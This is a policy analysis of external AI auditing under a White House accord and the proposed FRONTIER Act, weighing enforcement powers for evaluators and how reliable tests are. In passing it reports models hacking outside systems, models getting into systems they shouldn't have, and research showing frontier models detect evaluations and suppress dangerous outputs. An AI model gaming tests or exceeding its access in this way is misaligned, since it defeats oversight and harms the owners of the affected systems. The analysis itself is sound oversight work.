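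The outside auditor also assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company plans to review 5% of its agents' work and does so, the auditor could truthfully report that the control works, even if 5% is far too little to catch a problem like the one at OpenAI in July. Illinois's audits have the same weakness.

One existing law might give the promises some force because it lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sue companies that deceive consumers. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would risk a lawsuit. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that Trump set up to follow the accord. But the FTC would be unlikely to bring such a case against the president's wishes, and Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse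 of AI.

### The task force and its deadlines

Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it until about February 12, 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and began planning a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other incidents. Its leaders said late notification "will not be tolerated", though they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

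On December 3 the task force met the signatories and agreed on the accord's first dates. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears in its place.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the commitments from the White House's statement:

| Date | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
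| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The last commitment is the weakest because the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting by then, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story.

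A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. If it finishes the standards on January 31 and its board committee meets the same day, the committee will have little to review beyond the company's plans. A review several months later would probably be more useful, but the companies have not set a date for one.

### What the deadlines leave open

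The most basic gap is the lack of a clear definition of an auditor. The September accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", while the December statement mentions only an auditor. Neither sets a standard of competence or defines independence, so a company could choose METR, a large accounting firm or a small consultancy that depends on that company's fees. Even METR, with its long experience, has critics who think it is too close to Anthropic.

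It is also unclear whether existing arrangements qualify. METR takes no payment for its assessments of Anthropic, so Anthropic has not hired it in the usual sense. But the accord asks companies only to "partner" with an outsider, and Anthropic and OpenAI can reasonably argue that their embedded evaluators already meet the requirement. If they are right, the December deadline will affect the other four companies more.

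*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) lists several other gaps. The companies have to hire an auditor by December 31 but have no deadline for finishing an audit. The new controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", which the statement doesn't define. A company that misses a deadline faces no clear penalty.

The accord also does not specify what access auditors must get. A company could meet its terms by giving an auditor the raw reasoning of unreleased models, as METR received for its Frontier Risk Report, or only company policies. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, reviewing only the policies would not count as a frontier AI audit.

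Under the accord, the outside auditor reports to the board committee, not to the government or the public. A careful committee might act on an unfavorable report, and the directors can overrule managers. But the accord is also meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and a report they can't read gives them little reason for it. A company could announce that it had completed an independent audit without revealing that the auditor found its controls inadequate.

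These gaps would be fairly easy to close. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, which has already written about how to use outside assessors. The forum could propose a minimum level of access and a public summary of each audit. But its members are the companies under audit, so it has little reason to propose anything they would find uncomfortable.

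### Self-policing and its critics

Trump's case for the accord is partly practical. He told reporters that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into" them, and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He expects agencies such as the FBI to catch anyone who misuses a model. He also sees AI as a source of enormous economic growth and has cited China's refusal to hold back its own AI industry.

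David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, because companies earn trust by being safe.

The best argument for the accord may be its speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028 and Congress hasn't required any. A voluntary agreement is also easier to revise, which helps while nobody has settled how to audit a frontier developer. The government also keeps some power in reserve, as it showed with Anthropic in June.

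The argument from complexity is weaker. Complexity is a reason to keep detailed technical rules out of a statute, but it has not stopped METR, CAISI and the UK institute from examining frontier models when developers let them. The accord also depends on outsiders being able to do this work.

Critics think goodwill won't survive commercial pressure. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research center on technology and society, told NPR that the risks will fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. He argues that a company that rushes can come out ahead even when everyone else is worse off, because the public bears much of the cost of an accident. A promise without penalties does little to change the incentive to rush.

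His point was supported by a New York Times report on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some staff saw the problem but lacked the authority to stop the work. The accord's second layer, which calls for companies to "empower" an internal team, might help, but the executives still decide how much power the team gets.

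The companies' record on disclosure is somewhat better. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have publicly reported cases in which their models got into systems they shouldn't have. This is the sort of self-policing Trump praised, and an outside evaluator might not have discovered every case. But California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its subpoenas, and the accord's four layers don't require companies to tell the public about incidents.

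Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both signed the accord, called it "a start". Amodei had asked for considerably more in his June essay.

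## Arguments for and against giving evaluators enforcement powers

The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will report to company boards, and no law requires anyone to act on their findings. Evaluators could gain more power in four ways. A legislature could give a private evaluator authority of its own, or a regulator could appoint one for particular cases. An evaluator's certificate could become a condition of doing business, or a government institute could become a regulator.

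### Four routes to power

Giving a private evaluator its own legal authority is probably the hardest of these options to do well. The nearest precedent is FINRA, which works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, an agency that can rewrite its rules and reverse its penalties. An American AI evaluator would need similar supervision under the private nondelegation doctrine. FINRA checks thousands of brokerages against detailed rules, whereas an AI evaluator would judge a handful of companies and have few settled standards to apply.

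The option with the closest precedents is for a regulator to appoint the evaluator, as in Britain's section 166 reviews of banks and Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. But no US regulator has the power to appoint evaluators for AI developers, and a regulator that does have this power must still decide to order an evaluation.

An evaluator can also gain power if courts, insurers or customers start to insist on its certificate, as buyers of electrical goods did with Underwriters Laboratories. Weil describes a mild version of this in Connecticut, a pilot program under which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully shield them.

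This route needs a good certification standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Customers also can't demand a certificate for a model that its developer uses only internally, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

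A government institute with regulatory powers would avoid the nondelegation problem. Amodei has this kind of body in mind when he compares AI regulation to the Federal Aviation Administration. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would instead let an existing department, Homeland Security, order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Either approach needs a new law and many technical staff.

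The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, combines several of these ideas. Its strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed IVO, which would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The IVO would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. A new under secretary there could order extra assessments, for example after an incident, but only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model.

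### The case for more power

The simplest argument for enforcement powers is that without them, a developer can end an arrangement it doesn't like. A member of the biosecurity group SecureBio, commenting on the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, wanted the US government to require developers to let groups like it test models before release. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, "it is up to the individual labs". In *Send Them In*, the policy writer Anton Leicht complains that METR got only six days to investigate OpenAI's agents and then had to explain what OpenAI had put off limits.

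Both complaints support a legal right of access, which is a much smaller power than the authority to stop a release. Even that right would need limits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that outsiders can use ordinary paid access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities, so developers' reluctance to share more is at least partly justified.

A developer can also ignore what an evaluator finds. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model without any consequence isn't meaningful oversight. The best reply is that developers have fixed specific faults that government institutes found before release, though they might be less willing to act on a finding if it meant losing months of sales. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes with their own computing power and stable funding, which would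 publish what they find. This would make findings harder to dismiss, but it wouldn't give evaluators any power to punish developers.

Leicht argues for giving outside evaluators enforcement powers because the US government doesn't have enough people who can do this work, while evaluators can hire quickly and already know the developers' safety teams. They also don't belong to any of the departments competing to run AI policy, so their expertise would remain available whichever department won. Leicht also thinks placing government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

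These are good reasons for the government to use evaluators, but weaker reasons to let them give orders. Leicht wants all decisions to stay with the government. Evaluators are short of expertise too. A commentary in Fortune acknowledges that most experts in frontier AI safety work inside the companies, but predicts that the FRONTIER Act will draw some of them out.

The last argument is that evaluators could adapt faster than legislation. "Policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly," Amodei wrote in the essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act because it licenses evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom adds that evaluators could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the license of any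 evaluator whose work proved inadequate.

But better methods can't determine how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private evaluator might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to decide such questions. The under secretary would need to give evaluators much more specific criteria.

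Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time and suggests that the White House tell developers to give evaluators access. Developers would probably comply because they wouldn't want to sue the administration. This would be fast, but evaluators would have only as much authority as the current president wanted. Leicht calls the arrangement objectionable and would prefer a law.

### The case against

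Companies may share less with an evaluator that can punish them. Redwood Research's Buck describes a milder version of this problem in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. Scores that are easy to compare across companies help pressure them to behave better, but also give them more reason to withhold private information. The power to stop a release would give them a much stronger reason. The European think tank interface also wants developers to feel confident sharing information with assessors, and recommends accreditation and protection for commercial secrets.

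Leicht replies that evaluators have the most reason to be lenient now, while developers can choose whether to give them access. Once the government requires the evaluation, evaluators can be tougher. The law can also punish secrecy, and the FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing an evaluator access.

Penalties work best for obtaining documents that the evaluator knows to ask for. They do little to encourage an engineer to mention, unprompted, that something odd happened in training last week. Giving evaluators enforcement powers is therefore likely to make staff somewhat less candid, though the effect should be smaller if a different body decides on punishments, as in aviation.

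Enforcement powers could also make evaluators worse scientists. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that its top priority was developing the science of evaluations, and that it didn't need to be an auditor to do that. Buck gives an example of how the two roles can conflict. AI Lab Watch, which scores AI companies on safety, gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it. An enforcer has good reason to penalize nondisclosure, because otherwise companies could gain by hiding problems. But some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible because of this approach.

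An evaluator could avoid this by publishing its best guess and listing separately what the company refused to show. A regulator could then decide how to penalize the refusal.

Private bodies also lack democratic accountability. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that an earlier version of SB 813 didn't make clear whether a new state commission would have to consult the public on its standards, or whether courts could review them. The July staff analysis of the bill responded to this concern by suggesting the state's normal rulemaking process. The objection would apply even more to a private evaluator, because voters can't remove its board members and governors don't appoint them.

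A statute can supply much of the missing procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, show the developer the evidence, and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. But unless it had a constitutional claim, a developer could still lose up to 45 days of sales before any court could review the order. Government agencies need such rules too, as the unpublished order against Anthropic's models in June showed.

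The most immediate obstacle to giving evaluators enforcement powers may be a shortage of independent assessors. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

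Legal authority might attract people to evaluators, and Leicht thinks official recognition would help them recruit researchers who want influence without joining a developer. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). But advising a regulator takes much less time than evaluating a frontier model. A legislature that granted strong powers now might be giving them to one or two organizations it couldn't easily replace.

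### How reliable a test has to be

An honest, independent evaluator can still be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that small changes in a prompt can alter a result, that evaluators make coding errors, and that a model may answer the same question differently each time. Evaluators also have to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A model that fails a stand-in is safe only if it has no other way to do the dangerous task.

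*AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) cites research from OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic showing that frontier models can also detect when they are being evaluated and suppress dangerous outputs during the test. Mills describes a proposed Australian law that would require independent evaluations of frontier developers, so this problem could soon affect legal decisions there.

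Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, would be dangerous.

About seven in ten automatic bans would therefore fall on safe models. But a flag also raises the probability that a model is dangerous sixfold, so releasing it without further review would be reckless. The table shows how the results change with the assumptions.

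| Case | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Share of other models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 1.2% |
| Only 1% of all models are dangerous | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% of all models are dangerous | 67% | 5.3% |
| Models recognize the test, so it catches only 40% of dangerous ones | 17% | 3.4% |
| A second, independent test of equal quality has to confirm each flag | 77% | 1.9% |

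Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, so an evaluator can't know which row applies. If models recognize when they are being tested, a flag is weaker evidence of danger and a pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

A second test helps a lot, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. A model that detects that one scenario is artificial may detect it in the next one too. The second reviewer should therefore look at different evidence, such as records of the model's behavior during ordinary use inside the company.

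The right response also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that holding back a safe model for a two-week retest costs $50 million, and that banning it costs a further $500 million, or $500 million if there is no retest. These are the total costs of three ways of dealing with the 135 flagged models, counting only delays to safe models and harm from dangerous ones:

| Harm from releasing one dangerous model | Release them all | Ban them all | Hold and retest them all, then ban those that fail again |
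|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $8 billion | $47.5 billion | $11.1 billion |
| $1 billion | $40 billion | $47.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $400 billion | $47.5 billion | $89.5 billion |

The retest is the cheapest choice when a dangerous model would do between about $300 million and $4.75 billion of harm. Above that, banning every flagged model costs less, even though most of them are safe, because the retest wrongly clears eight dangerous models. A regulator could still order a second review at that level of harm, but it would keep the model off the market in the meantime and demand much stronger evidence before clearing it.

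If a dangerous model would do more than about $43 billion of harm, then by the same arithmetic, banning even the models that passed is justified, because 10 of those 865 are dangerous. For a possible trillion-dollar catastrophe, this test is too weak to decide whether to release a model, so developers and regulators would need better tests, or safeguards that work even when the tests are wrong.

An evaluator can usually establish whether a developer refused it access, skipped a test the developer had promised to run, or left a safeguard switched off. These findings are much more reliable than forecasts of a model's dangers. A law could therefore penalize such failures automatically with few false alarms, and leave the forecasts to an official's judgment.

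### An evaluator's veto or a regulator's deadline

Suppose an evaluator concludes, four days before a model's planned release, that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A law could let the evaluator stop the release, or it could require a regulator to decide within a fixed time how to respond.

With its own veto, the evaluator could stop the release immediately, and no politician could suppress the finding. That matters if the government is slow or close to the industry. But given the numbers above, the model is more likely to be safe than dangerous, and its developer would have to wait for an appeal before releasing it. In the United States, a veto would also be the hardest arrangement to defend under the private nondelegation doctrine.

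An evaluator with a veto would also need lawyers and an appeals process. It might hesitate to report a danger it was only moderately sure of, because the finding could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars.

The FRONTIER Act would largely leave enforcement decisions to a regulator. An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

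A provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an order, with criminal charges for willful violations.

But the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on a referral. In the example, the referral might arrive on Thursday, and the developer could release the model on Friday before anyone in the department had read it.

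Congress could fix this by having each referral delay the model's release for 14 days and requiring the Secretary, within that time, to suspend the model or give written reasons for allowing the release. The workload should be manageable, since evaluators who tested 40 frontier models a year with the accuracy assumed above would flag about five.

| | The evaluator has a veto | The regulator has a deadline |
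|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the release for months | The evaluator | The regulator |
| When someone else reviews the evidence | After the ban begins | During the 14-day delay |
| Cost to a safe model | The length of an appeal | Two weeks, if the regulator clears it |
| Result if officials do nothing | The ban stays in place | Depends on what the law says about a missed deadline |
| US constitutional risk | High | Lower, especially if an official has to approve the delay |
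| What the evaluator needs | Technical staff, lawyers and an appeals process | Technical staff who can explain their evidence |

The law would also have to say what happens if the Secretary misses the deadline. Keeping the model blocked would give the evaluator a veto whenever officials were slow, but allowing the release would let officials override the evaluator's finding by doing nothing. US merger law takes the second approach. Companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days and can then complete it, unless officials ask for more information or go to court. Allowing the release is probably the better default for AI too, as long as the government has to disclose that it let the deadline pass.

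A regulator's review would also help when evaluators flag too many models. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate protections, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This is a good incentive against leniency, but an evaluator would face little penalty for an unnecessary referral, so it might refer any model it had doubts about. If that doubled the share of safe models flagged to 20%, only about 17% of flagged models would be dangerous. An evaluator with a veto would then block twice as many safe models, while a regulator reviewing referrals could clear most of them within two weeks.

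The weakness of this design is the regulator. The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee and could overrule the under secretary responsible for AI security. State attorneys general could ask to receive referrals and sue over violations of the Act, but they couldn't suspend a model. The bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders, but not rejected referrals. Officials would find it much harder to ignore a referral if evaluators had a right to announce that they had made one, without revealing dangerous details.
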